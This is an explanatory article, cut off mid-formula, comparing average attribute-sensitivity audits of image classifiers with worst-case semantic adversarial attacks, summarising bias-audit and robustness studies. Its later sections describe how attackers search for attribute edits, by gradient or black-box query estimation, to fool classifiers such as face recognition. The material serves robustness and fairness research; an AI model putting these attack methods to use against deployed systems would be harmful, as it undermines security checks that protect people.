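# Average Attribute Sensitivity and Worst-Case Semantic Attacks in Image Classifiers

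## What is the difference between measuring an attribute's effect and searching for an edit that fools the classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as smiling or not smiling. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote down. Researchers therefore often study a classifier by changing one thing in a picture and recording what happens to the output. The thing they change is called an attribute if it has an everyday name, such as hair colour, age, background or the angle of an object.

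In a sampling audit, the tester chooses edits without regard to the classifier's outputs, applies them to many pictures and averages the resulting change. In a semantic attack, the tester uses the classifier's outputs to search for an edit that produces a wrong label. The results can seem to contradict each other even when both tests use the same classifier, pictures and editing software, largely because the average change can be small while some edits still produce wrong labels.

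### Classifiers, edits and true labels

A two-category classifier computes a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1 for a picture $x$, then uses a threshold to turn the score into a label. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities and set the threshold at 0.5, so a score of 0.51 means "smiling" and 0.49 means "not smiling". An edit that barely moves the score can therefore change the label, while one that moves it a long way may not.

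The edits usually come from a generative model, a network trained on many photographs to produce realistic ones. The generator of Denton and colleagues builds a face from a list of numbers. Shifting the list in one direction adds makeup and shifting it the other way removes it. Most of the face stays the same, though generators often change more than the named attribute. Newer tools take written instructions. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* to alter sex-related features such as facial hair and jawline in existing photographs.

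Editing pictures helps because comparing photographs that already differ can make an attribute seem to affect a classifier when it doesn't. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of bicycles and cars. The two often appear together, so a classifier's bicycle score will tend to be higher in pictures that contain cars, even if the cars play no part in the computation. Removing the cars and leaving everything else in place shows whether they affect the score. The paper also reports a small experiment in which a network had to sort pictures of a single coloured bar into horizontal and vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the trained network's answer, but TCAV, an older method that works from correlations, gave colour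 the highest possible score, 1.0.

Every test also needs an edit family, which is the set of allowed edits. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. One of their tests used 31 angles and five positions along each axis from this range, for a total of 775 edits per picture. Results of either kind hold only for the edit family tested, so a classifier that passes with rotations of up to 30 degrees may fail at 40.

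Finally, the edit must leave the true label unchanged. If an edit to someone's age also turns the smile into a frown, the classifier is right to answer "not smiling". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term content-preserving perturbation for any change, however visible, that preserves the content. For example, an edited picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Checking this takes human judgement, and many edits fail. Jung and colleagues generated 720 edited pairs from one collection of faces and 632 from another. Five people judged whether each edit had changed the intended features correctly and left the rest of the face alone. The researchers kept only the pairs with at least three approving votes, which left 230 from the first collection and 144 from the second.

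### Four measures

Let $e$ be an edit, $e(x)$ the edited version of picture $x$, and $y(x)$ the label the classifier gives to $x$. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over pictures, and $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average over edits. The tester draws the edits by a stated rule, such as drawing each permitted edit equally often.

The signed average effect is the mean change in the score:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_e\,\big[f(e(x)) - f(x)\big]$$

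Goyal and colleagues define essentially this quantity, comparing pictures with and without the attribute, and Denton and colleagues call their version score sensitivity. Increases and decreases cancel in the signed average. If adding a beard lowers the smile score by 0.2 on half the pictures and raises it by 0.2 on the other half, the average effect is zero.

The mean absolute effect ignores direction, and in the beard example it is 0.2:

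$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_e\,\big|f(e(x)) - f(x)\big|$$

Denton and colleagues mention this measure in a footnote but set it aside because they were looking for systematic bias, a push in a consistent direction. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a signed effect of zero alone is not enough to conclude that the attribute has no influence. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for text classifiers, defines both a signed effect and an absolute one.

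The flip rate counts labels instead of scores. The bracket below equals 1 when the label changes and 0 when it does not:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbf{1}\big[y(e(x)) \neq y(x)\big]$$

Jung and colleagues measured this under the name counterfactual disparity, using edits chosen without regard to the classifier. For classifiers with ordinary training, editing the sex-related features flipped 10.26% of the predicted labels in a test for blond hair and 18.06% in a test for smiling. A few of those flips may be correct, because human judges found in a second check that the edits had also changed about 4% of the hair-colour and smile attributes in the first collection and about 6% in the second.

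Worst-case accuracy needs one more symbol, $t(x)$, for the true label:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\min_{e}\,\mathbf{1}\big[y(e(x)) = t(x)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Taking the minimum over the permitted edits means that a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every one of them.

All four formulas average over pictures. The first three also average over edits, whereas worst-case accuracy takes the minimum over edits. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison using error instead of accuracy, so the minimum becomes a maximum. Its two formulas differ only in whether they take the average or the maximum over perturbations before averaging over the data. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) relates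 the two measures for a single picture, using the share of nearby variants that keep the picture's label. The worst-case measure shows only whether that share is below 100%, not how far below.

If the family contains one edit per picture, the inner average and the inner maximum are the same. In the test by Jung and colleagues, each photograph has one edited counterpart, so 10.26% is both the average flip rate and the worst-case flip rate (the share of pictures that at least one permitted edit flips). With more edits, the two rates can differ. If there are $K$ equally likely edits, a picture that flips under at least one of them has a flip rate of at least $1/K$, so the worst-case rate can be up to $K$ times the average. With 100 edits, an average flip rate of 1% could mean that every picture has one edit that flips it.

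### Two classifiers, P and Q

Suppose we test both classifiers on 100 pictures with 100 permitted edits for each, which makes 10,000 edited pictures. We assume that both classifiers label every original correctly and that no edit changes a true label. Every flip is then a mistake, so worst-case accuracy is 100% minus the worst-case flip rate.

For each picture, exactly 5 of the 100 edits change classifier P's prediction. All 100 edits change classifier Q's prediction on the same 40 pictures, and none changes it on the other 60.

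| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among 10,000 edited pictures | 500 | 4,000 |
| Average flip rate | 5% | 40% |
| Pictures that at least one edit flips | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Worst-case flip rate | 100% | 40% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 60% |

Q is eight times as sensitive as P on average, but P is the weaker classifier in the worst case. Every one of P's pictures can be edited within the family to fool it, while no edit in the family fools Q on 60 of its pictures. Both measures are correct, even though they rank P and Q in opposite orders.

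The averages depend on how the auditor samples the edits. Suppose P's five damaging edits are the most extreme changes of age, and the auditor samples mild changes more often than extreme ones. The flip rate under sampled edits then falls below 5%, but the worst-case flip rate stays at 100% because the extreme edits are still permitted.

The result also depends on how many edits the tester tries. One random edit per picture will flip about 5 of P's pictures and 40 of Q's. If the tester instead draws ten random edits independently for each picture and counts the picture as broken when any of them flips it, the expected share of P's pictures counted as broken is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. P and Q then look equally bad, and with more draws P looks worse.

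The worst-case figure for P doesn't show whether the same edits work on every picture. The same five edits might flip all 100 pictures, and an attacker could then apply any one of them blindly to every picture. Or the damaging edits might vary so evenly from picture to picture that no single edit flips more than five pictures. Both versions of P have the same average flip rate. They also have the same worst-case accuracy, because the minimum in the formula selects an edit separately for each picture.

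Real classifiers show both patterns. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks of the time on every rotation and shift in their grid. Most pictures had only a few damaging edits, as in P, but a significant fraction were misclassified under 20% or more of the edits, which is closer to Q.

### Reliance and vulnerability

The averages measure reliance, which is how much the attribute drives the classifier's predictions. Reliance is a matter of degree and applies to a stated population of pictures and edits. The worst case concerns vulnerability, which is whether some permitted edit can break a prediction, and for any one picture the answer is yes or no. Q relies more on the edited attribute than P does, at least as measured by the flip rate, but P is vulnerable on more pictures. Han and colleagues make the same distinction by purpose, with security motivating the worst-case view and the average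 suiting people who want to understand or debug a model.

Average effects are commonly used in bias audits. Denton and colleagues wanted to know whether a smile detector's output would change if the person in the picture had longer hair or a beard, neither of which should matter to a smile. Someone who puts such a detector into a camera needs to know how it performs across the people it will photograph, and a single odd picture in which a beard flips the label shows very little about that. The method also applies to objects other than faces and to questions other than fairness. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the backgrounds, sizes, positions and directions of objects, and found that a small change of background lowered the accuracy of then-current models by 9.23% on average.

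Security tests need to look for the worst case because an attacker does not choose edits at random. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study face recognition for surveillance and access control. They search for slight changes of age or pose that make the system fail although a human observer still sees the same person. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get it past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers will tolerate a good deal, and needs only one version that gets through. Such tests also have a legal purpose. The European Commission's *Article 15* page on the EU's AI Act lists adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake, among the attacks that high-risk systems must have measures against once those rules apply.

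Gilmer and colleagues also explain why an average is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform against an adversary. If a procedure for editing pictures does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of pictures. The defender can collect samples from it, measure the error rate and train on them. An attacker who adapts to the model does not draw from a fixed distribution, so the error rate on earlier edits may not hold for the next one.

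Some researchers consider the average the more practical measure even for robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 trained models on both kinds of measure, using small pixel changes, and argues that many applications only need the risk of a damaging perturbation to stay below an acceptable threshold. That argument is sound when the edits come from weather, lighting or camera angle, but it is much weaker when a person chooses the edit, because a 5% flip rate under random edits does not estimate how often that person will succeed.

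## How does an audit estimate an attribute's effect by sampling or sweeping edits?

A sampling audit requires a way to edit images, a rule for choosing the edits and a measure to average. Denton and colleagues combined these in a simple form in 2019 to audit their smile detector. Researchers have since kept this plan but replaced the image editor, had people check the edits and changed several attributes at once.

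### Moving a face in one direction

The smile study's generator builds each face from a list of 128 numbers called a latent code. No single number controls age or makeup, so the researchers had to find a direction in the latent space, the set of all possible codes, that does. For each attribute, they took 800 photographs that had it and 800 that didn't, and used a second network, the encoder, to estimate each photograph's latent code. They trained a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to tell the two sets of codes apart. The direction at right angles to that boundary leads most directly from faces without the attribute to faces with it. The researchers scaled this direction to length one and called it the attribute vector, $\mathbf{d}_a$.

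Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in these photographs, so a direction for one of them could easily have included smiling too. To prevent this, the researchers made smiling faces equally common in both sets.

For the audit itself, they drew random codes $\mathbf{z}$, generated a face from each and then generated the face again from $\mathbf{z} + \lambda\mathbf{d}_a$. The strength $\lambda$ ran in even steps from −1 to 1. Positive values add the attribute and negative values remove it. The score sensitivity at each strength is

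$$S(f \circ G, \lambda\mathbf{d}_a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\big[f(G(\mathbf{z} + \lambda\mathbf{d}_a)) - f(G(\mathbf{z}))\big]$$

where $G$ is the generator and $f$ is the smile score. This is the signed average effect for one particular edit. The classification sensitivity uses the label $y$, which is 1 for "smiling" and 0 for "not smiling", in place of the score:

$$S(y \circ G, \lambda\mathbf{d}_a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\big[y(G(\mathbf{z} + \lambda\mathbf{d}_a)) - y(G(\mathbf{z}))\big]$$

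This second figure is a net change, counting flips to "smiling" as +1 and flips away from it as −1, so the researchers also measured each direction separately. $S^{0 \to 1}$ is the share of "not smiling" faces that become "smiling", and $S^{1 \to 0}$ is the share of "smiling" faces that become "not smiling". Suppose half the faces start with each label, and an edit flips 8% of the "not smiling" faces and 6% of the "smiling" ones. The flip rate is 7%, but the classification sensitivity is 1 percentage point.

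The average score changed roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, so a few strengths would have been enough to describe the change. The effects were larger for faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, likely because networks of this kind usually compute an unbounded number and then map it to the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The slope of the standard curve at score $f$ is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.05 at 0.95. The same small change in the unbounded number therefore moves a score near 0.5 about five times as far as one near 0.95. Borderline faces also need only a small change in score to cross the threshold, so the classification sensitivity rose even more than the score sensitivity.

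Denton and colleagues moved every face in the same direction and by the same amounts, regardless of the classifier's output. They contrast this with methods that search for the change that most affects the output.

Adding makeup sometimes also removed a beard or changed hair length, so part of a measured makeup effect might be due to those changes. Edit strengths are also hard to compare between attributes, since a step of length one in the latent space may change a face's age a lot and its hair colour only a little. The researchers checked the pictures by eye and recommended studies with human raters.

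### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rely on human raters in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They wanted to know why classifiers that label faces as male or female make more mistakes on some groups than on others. An earlier test of three commercial systems, using portraits of members of six national parliaments, found much higher error rates for dark-skinned women. That test was observational, meaning that the researchers compared existing photographs without editing them.

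Balakrishnan's team instead built grids of synthetic faces, called transects, each generated from one starting code. Each axis of a grid changes one attribute. Their main experiment used three axes with two values each: light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Each grid therefore held eight matched faces, and 1,000 grids gave 8,000. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers adjusted each attribute's direction so that moving along it kept a face at the same distance from the boundaries for the other attributes.

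Paid annotators then rated each face for attributes such as perceived gender, skin colour, age, makeup and facial hair, with five ratings per attribute. Including the ratings used to find the directions, the total was about 520,000. The researchers used these ratings rather than the generator's settings as the correct labels, so a face generated as a woman but rated as a man was labelled "male". They removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

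To separate the attributes, they fitted a logistic regression to the classifiers' errors:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each of the 17 variables $x_j$ is 1 if the face has a certain property, such as dark skin, and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the property changes the log odds of an error when the other variables stay fixed, so a coefficient of 0.7 would roughly double the odds. For both classifiers, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, but skin colour had a negligible effect.

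Yet the same two classifiers made more mistakes on dark-skinned women when the researchers tested them on parliamentary portraits. The researchers attribute this to hair length, because the grids showed that short hair raises the error rate for women, and the portraits contained almost no light-skinned women with short hair. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women wrong, whatever their skin colour. If 70% of the dark-skinned women in a collection have short hair but only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rate will be 14.6% for dark-skinned women and 3.8% for light-skinned women. Skin colour would appear to have a large effect on the error rate, even though changing skin colour alone would not affect it.

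The observational result correctly shows that error rates were higher for dark-skinned women in that collection, but it doesn't identify the cause. This matters in practice because the portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the grids suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

The finding that skin colour has a negligible effect is less secure than the design might suggest. When the generator turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women, it tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. A classifier might use the earrings to recognise these women, which could hide a real effect of skin colour. The finding also doesn't carry over to other tasks. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the method to systems that decide whether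 two pictures show the same person. It used 48,000 pairs of synthetic pictures and about 555,000 human ratings, and all three systems tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. The two results are compatible, because the edits in this study changed several features that people associate with race at once, not skin colour alone.

### Audits with newer image editors

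A generator trained on faces can only produce faces, but diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step, can follow written descriptions to edit almost any photograph. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one to audit classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The system first captions a picture. A language model then changes one part of the caption, which may be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (from photograph to painting, for example). The diffusion model redraws the picture to match. Automatic filters discard captions that change the true category and pictures that fit the new caption badly. None of these steps uses the classifier's answers, so the edits are sampled, not searched for.

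Four classifiers lost between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points of accuracy on the edited pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 79.86% to 74.01%. To check whether redrawing alone caused the drop, the researchers also had the diffusion model reproduce the original pictures without edits, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. They also measured the mean absolute change in the classifier's confidence in the true category, which was largest for background edits.

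However, the drop probably overstates the classifiers' mistakes. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. For the other 5%, a classifier that no longer predicts the original label may well be right. Such pictures could account for a good part of a drop of 4 to 8 points.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) also uses background edits, applying a fixed list of them to diffusion models that serve as classifiers. Such a model tries to reconstruct the image given each candidate label and returns the label with the smallest error. New background colours lowered its accuracy from 91.43% to 76.76%, and new textures lowered it to 72.38%, while a conventional baseline model scored 92.00% and 90.10% on the same edits. The study attributes this weakness to summing the error over all pixels, which lets a large background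 outweigh the object.

Medical researchers have compared audits with what happens when the attribute really changes. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner. They then used a generator (not a diffusion model) to alter each X-ray to look as if it came from another make. They also had real X-rays from the other scanner, so they could measure both the predicted and the actual change in average precision, a score for how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Across 18 classifiers, the correlation between the two changes was 0.93. With the best simple distortion, a change in sharpness, the correlation was only 0.30.

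The correlation was 0.85 for edits to the patient's recorded sex, 0.95 for edits to scanner and sex together, and 0.69 on mammograms, where the edited pictures correctly predicted a fall in performance but underestimated its size. This is good evidence that an average over sampled edits can predict behaviour on real pictures. However, the classifiers share training methods and test pictures, so they are not 18 independent cases, and the generator had already seen X-rays from the scanner it was imitating.

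Good edits are still hard to produce. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, changed the direction from which an X-ray appears to have been taken. A separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of the edited pictures, but it agreed with the original record about fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. Some of that disagreement may be the classifier's error, and an auditor measuring how the view affects a diagnosis of fluid would need to find out how much.

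The audits so far start from a list of attributes that the auditor has chosen. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent draw up the list. The agent proposes an attribute, generates and edits pictures to test it, and revises it in light of the classifier's scores. It found, for instance, that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. To evaluate the agent's final description, the researchers generate 20 new pictures from the description alone, 10 that should score high and 10 that should score low, so the pictures used to measure an attribute's influence are not the ones used to find it. The agent did less well when either of two attributes was enough for a high score, and named both in only 20% of cases.

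### Changing several factors at once

Most of these audits change one feature of an image and keep the rest fixed. In real photographs, however, defects tend to occur together. In poor light, for example, a camera may produce both blur and noise. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues therefore measured the effect of one factor while others also varied, in the 2026 conference paper *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*. Their factors are properties of the imaging process, such as blur, contrast and noise.

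The auditor first draws a graph with an arrow from each factor to the factors it influences. The average causal effect of moving factor $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde{v}$ is then

$$\text{ACE}(V: v \to \tilde{v}) = \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid do(V = \tilde{v})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid do(V = v)\big]$$

where $M$ is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expression $do(V = v)$ means that the auditor sets $V$ to $v$ in every picture and lets the other factors vary as the graph prescribes. The researchers simulated ten such environments with five factors each, and applied them to the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They measured the smallest step, from no distortion to mild distortion, and contrast this with taking the maximum over all possible steps.

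The results for ResNet-50 show how much the company of other factors matters. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Factor | Alone | Environment 0 | Environment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0 | −4.8 |
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 | −12.4 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −5.3 | −3.9 |

Impulse noise, which scatters very bright and dark pixels over the picture, lowers accuracy four times as much alone as in environment 0. This is probably because the other distortions in environment 0 already make the classifier fail on many pictures, leaving fewer for the noise to affect. The three figures for noise measure its effect under different conditions, so none is correct in general.

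The method can also work without edited pictures. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts from the factor values whether the classifier will be right. For each picture, they used this model to make two predictions, one with $V$ at the old value and one with $V$ at the new value, and then averaged the differences across pictures. These estimates differed from the true effects by less than one percentage point on average, and they stayed close even when the researchers deleted up to four arrows from the graph. But these results come from a simulation, where every relevant factor is recorded. Public photo collections usually lack such details, and an unrecorded factor could bias the estimates, as hair length did in the test on parliamentary portraits.

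A similar problem arises with faces when an edit changes several attributes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) audited a network that predicts whether annotators called a celebrity "attractive". Changing hair to black flipped 10.3% of the labels, and flips to "attractive" exceeded flips away from it by 1.8% of the pictures. When the edit also made the skin pale, the flip rate rose to 18.0% and the excess to 15.8%. The 14-point rise in the excess is not a reliable estimate of the effect of pale skin, because the researchers left out pictures that already had the attribute in question, so the two edits may not have been applied to the same people. Subtracting one excess from the other also assumes that pale skin has the same effect whatever the hair colour.

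### Which pictures, and which strengths?

An attribute's average effect depends on the population of pictures. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that their measurements are a property of the algorithm and so hold for any population, but in their own data short hair raised the error rate for women and made almost no difference for men. If shortening the hair adds 10 points to the error rate for women and nothing for men, the average effect is 5 points in a population that is half women and 1 point in one that is a tenth women. An auditor can predict the average effect in a new population only by measuring the effect separately for each relevant group and weighting the results by each group's share of that population.

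Researchers often have good reasons for choosing a particular population, but the choice limits what the average means. The *LANCE* team used 15 categories for which classifiers were already known to rely on an object's surroundings, so the drop in accuracy they measured is probably larger than it would be across all of ImageNet. In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues edited hair length in 160 celebrity photographs, 40 from each combination of sex and true label. This gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, which is useful for comparing groups but doesn't estimate the flip rate in the whole collection. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited only the faces in real photographs and tested five models that answer questions about pictures. It explicitly warns that its results are disparities under a standard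 procedure, not estimates of bias in natural images.

The choice of strengths can change the answer just as much. If an attribute's average effect on the score is exactly proportional to the strength, $S(\lambda) = c\lambda$, much as in the smile study, an auditor who uses only full-strength edits will report $c$. One who draws $\lambda$ evenly between 0 and 1 will report $c/2$, and one who draws it evenly between −1 and 1 will report zero, because the rises and falls cancel. All three results are correct for the same classifier, but they average over different strengths. Reporting the whole curve, as Denton's team did, avoids the problem.

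No edit strength is a neutral default. Stammel and colleagues point out that a weak distortion may have no measurable effect, while a strong one may make the picture unrealistic, and that the right level probably differs between datasets and models. The best choice for predicting performance in use is the range of strengths that occurs there, if it is known. The scanner edits had an advantage because their target was a real machine rather than an arbitrary setting on a scale.

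The mix of edit types also affects the average. In *LANCE*, a language model rewrote captions, and about 14,000 of its 35,000 edits changed the background, the type of edit with the largest effect. A test with equal numbers of each type would probably have produced a smaller average.

### How many pictures?

Even with the population and the edits settled, an audit uses only a sample of the possible pictures. For a flip rate $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ independent pictures, the usual 95% confidence interval is

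$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

As a baseline, Dash and colleagues brightened the 10,000 pictures in their sample, and 19.2% of the labels flipped. The standard error is 0.0039, so the interval runs from 18.4% to 20.0%. The net change, which is flips to "attractive" minus flips away from it, was −0.1% of the pictures. Its standard error is $\sqrt{(\hat{p} - \hat{b}^2)/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of labels that flipped and $\hat{b}$ is the net change. This comes to 0.0044, so the interval runs from −1.0% to 0.8%. The data are therefore consistent with brightness having no net effect, although nearly a fifth of the labels changed.

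With 160 pictures, as in the hair-length test, the uncertainty is much greater. Suppose 16 labels flip, a rate of 10%. The simple formula gives 5.4% to 14.6%, but it becomes unreliable when flips are few. If no labels flip at all, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the auditor had proved that flips never happen. The Wilson interval, which Balakrishnan's team used for their error rates, avoids this:

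$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If an edit flips the classifier's prediction on 16 of 160 pictures, the 95% Wilson interval for the flip rate is 6.2% to 15.6%. If it flips none, the interval is 0 to 2.3%, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of about one flip in 43 pictures. To estimate a flip rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs around 3,500 pictures, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

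Both formulas assume that the pictures are independent, but several edits of one photograph are not. Classifier Q from the earlier example flips under all 100 edits on 40 of its 100 pictures and under none on the rest. If the auditor treats the 10,000 edited pictures as independent, the interval around the 40% flip rate is about ±1 point. But all 100 edits of a picture give the same result, so the audit has only 100 independent observations and the correct margin is about ±10 points. By contrast, exactly 5 of 100 edits flip each of Classifier P's pictures, so every picture has the same flip rate and a handful of pictures would be enough.

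One remedy is to calculate a flip rate for each original picture first, then base the interval on how much these rates vary. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of related results and recalculates the average each time. The study of face-only edits used a version that redraws templates, to avoid counting many results from one template as independent evidence. Neither method accounts for faults in the edits themselves. If an image editor adds a beard whenever it lengthens a man's hair, testing another 10,000 pictures will only narrow the interval around the wrong flip rate.

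## How does an attack find an attribute edit that flips the label?

Like a sampling audit, an attack starts with an image editor and an edit family, but it uses the classifier's output to choose the next edit, or at least to decide when to stop.

### The general procedure

Let $G(x, \mathbf{a})$ be the picture that the editor makes from $x$ when the attributes take the values $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_k)$. The attacker first fixes the edit family by choosing the attributes and a permitted range for each. The next requirement is a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. If $F_c$ is the classifier's score for category $c$ and $t$ is the true category, a common choice is the margin

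$$J(\mathbf{a}) = \max_{c \neq t} F_c(G(x, \mathbf{a})) - F_t(G(x, \mathbf{a}))$$

which is the score of the best wrong category minus the score of the right one. Suppose a smiling face scores 0.7 for "smiling" and 0.3 for "not smiling". The margin is −0.4, and the attacker has to find permitted values of $\mathbf{a}$ that raise it above zero.

The simplest search draws attribute values at random and stops at the first wrong label. A grid search tries values at regular intervals instead. Both need only the predicted label, so they work on a classifier that the attacker can use but not inspect. However, the number of edits in a grid grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten values per attribute, six attributes take a million edits.

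An attacker who has the classifier's internal weights can calculate which way to go. The chain rule gives the slope of the margin with respect to the attributes:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} J = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mathbf{a}}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{G} J$$

The first factor is the effect of each attribute on each pixel, and the last is the effect of each pixel on the margin. The attacker moves $\mathbf{a}$ a little in this direction, brings it back into the permitted range if necessary, and repeats. This method scales well to many attributes, but it can stall at values where every small step makes the margin worse for the attacker, as Engstrom and colleagues found with rotations.

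Many commercial systems return scores but keep their weights private. The attacker can then estimate the slope by testing pairs of nearby edits:

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} = \frac{1}{2q\eta}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[J(\mathbf{a} + \eta\mathbf{u}_i) - J(\mathbf{a} - \eta\mathbf{u}_i)\big]\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Here the $\mathbf{u}_i$ are random directions and $\eta$ is a small step, so each estimate takes $2q$ queries (submissions to the classifier). *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimator of this form, among others. An attacker with no access to the classifier can still run the search on a substitute and hope the result also fools the real one. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) recolours pictures this way, using a substitute's gradients.

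### A gradient search over face attributes

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a small network that labels celebrity faces as male or female. Their main editor was a Fader Network, which compresses a face into a code that leaves out the chosen attributes and then rebuilds the face from the code and whatever attribute values the user supplies. The algorithm begins with the face's initial attribute values and repeats these steps:

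1. Generate the edited face and run the classifier on it.
2. Compute the loss $\max(0, -J)$, which reaches zero when the right category loses its lead.
3. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the generator, and adjust the attribute values to reduce the loss.
4. Generate the face again, and stop if the label has changed or the steps have run out.

The paper prints the two terms of the loss in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, because that order would make the loss zero for every correctly classified face and leave the search no gradient to follow. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The single-attribute search adjusts only one number, between −3 and 3.

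The researchers ran the attack on 500 test faces. The classifier's normal accuracy was 99.7% according to the main text and 95.6% according to the appendix. Searching over eyeglasses alone cut accuracy to 52%, age alone to 35% and nose shape alone to 14%. Searching over three attributes at once, such as age, chubbiness and pale skin, cut it to 1% to 3%. A second classifier, which predicted age, was 48% to 70% accurate under single-attribute attacks and 7% to 28% accurate under three-attribute attacks. The method also worked on street scenes, where edits to the time of day made a classifier mistake cars for trucks or traffic signs.

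### Why more attributes usually strengthen an attack

This is partly because a search over glasses and age can keep age fixed, so it still includes every glasses-only edit. Adding an attribute can therefore lower worst-case accuracy but can't raise it.

In practice, a search may still do worse with more attributes, because it has a larger space to explore. When Joshi's team chained three single-attribute editors for glasses, age and nose shape, accuracy was 18%, compared with 14% for nose shape alone. Each editor in the chain also rebuilds the face and loses some detail, so the two tests used slightly different pictures. The choice of editor made a bigger difference. With AttGAN, a different face editor, a search over five attributes left accuracy at 70.4%, far above the figures for three attributes in a Fader Network. Adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute in AttGAN cut accuracy to 39.4%.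 This is the cleanest comparison because the editor stays the same, but eyebrows may matter a lot to this classifier, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attributes.

The researchers built a synthetic test that limited the attack to changing each picture along $k$ chosen directions, so they could control $k$ directly. They made 500 pictures of 100 pixels each by adding noise to ten images of handwritten digits, and trained a small network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The network classified 99.6% of test pictures correctly. Its accuracy under attack fell as $k$ rose, both when the edits added patterns to the picture and when they rescaled parts of it. Adding patterns reduced accuracy more at every $k$.

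The researchers also derived a bound for linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight, add up the results and choose a label by the sign of the sum. Suppose the pictures of the two classes scatter around two opposite centres with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $m$ be the average distance of the sum from zero on the correct side. Each attribute adds its own pattern to the picture and so shifts the sum, and shifts from several attributes add together. If $p$ is the probability that at least one permitted edit produces a wrong label, the bound has the form

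$$p \le \exp\left(-\frac{(m - kc\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

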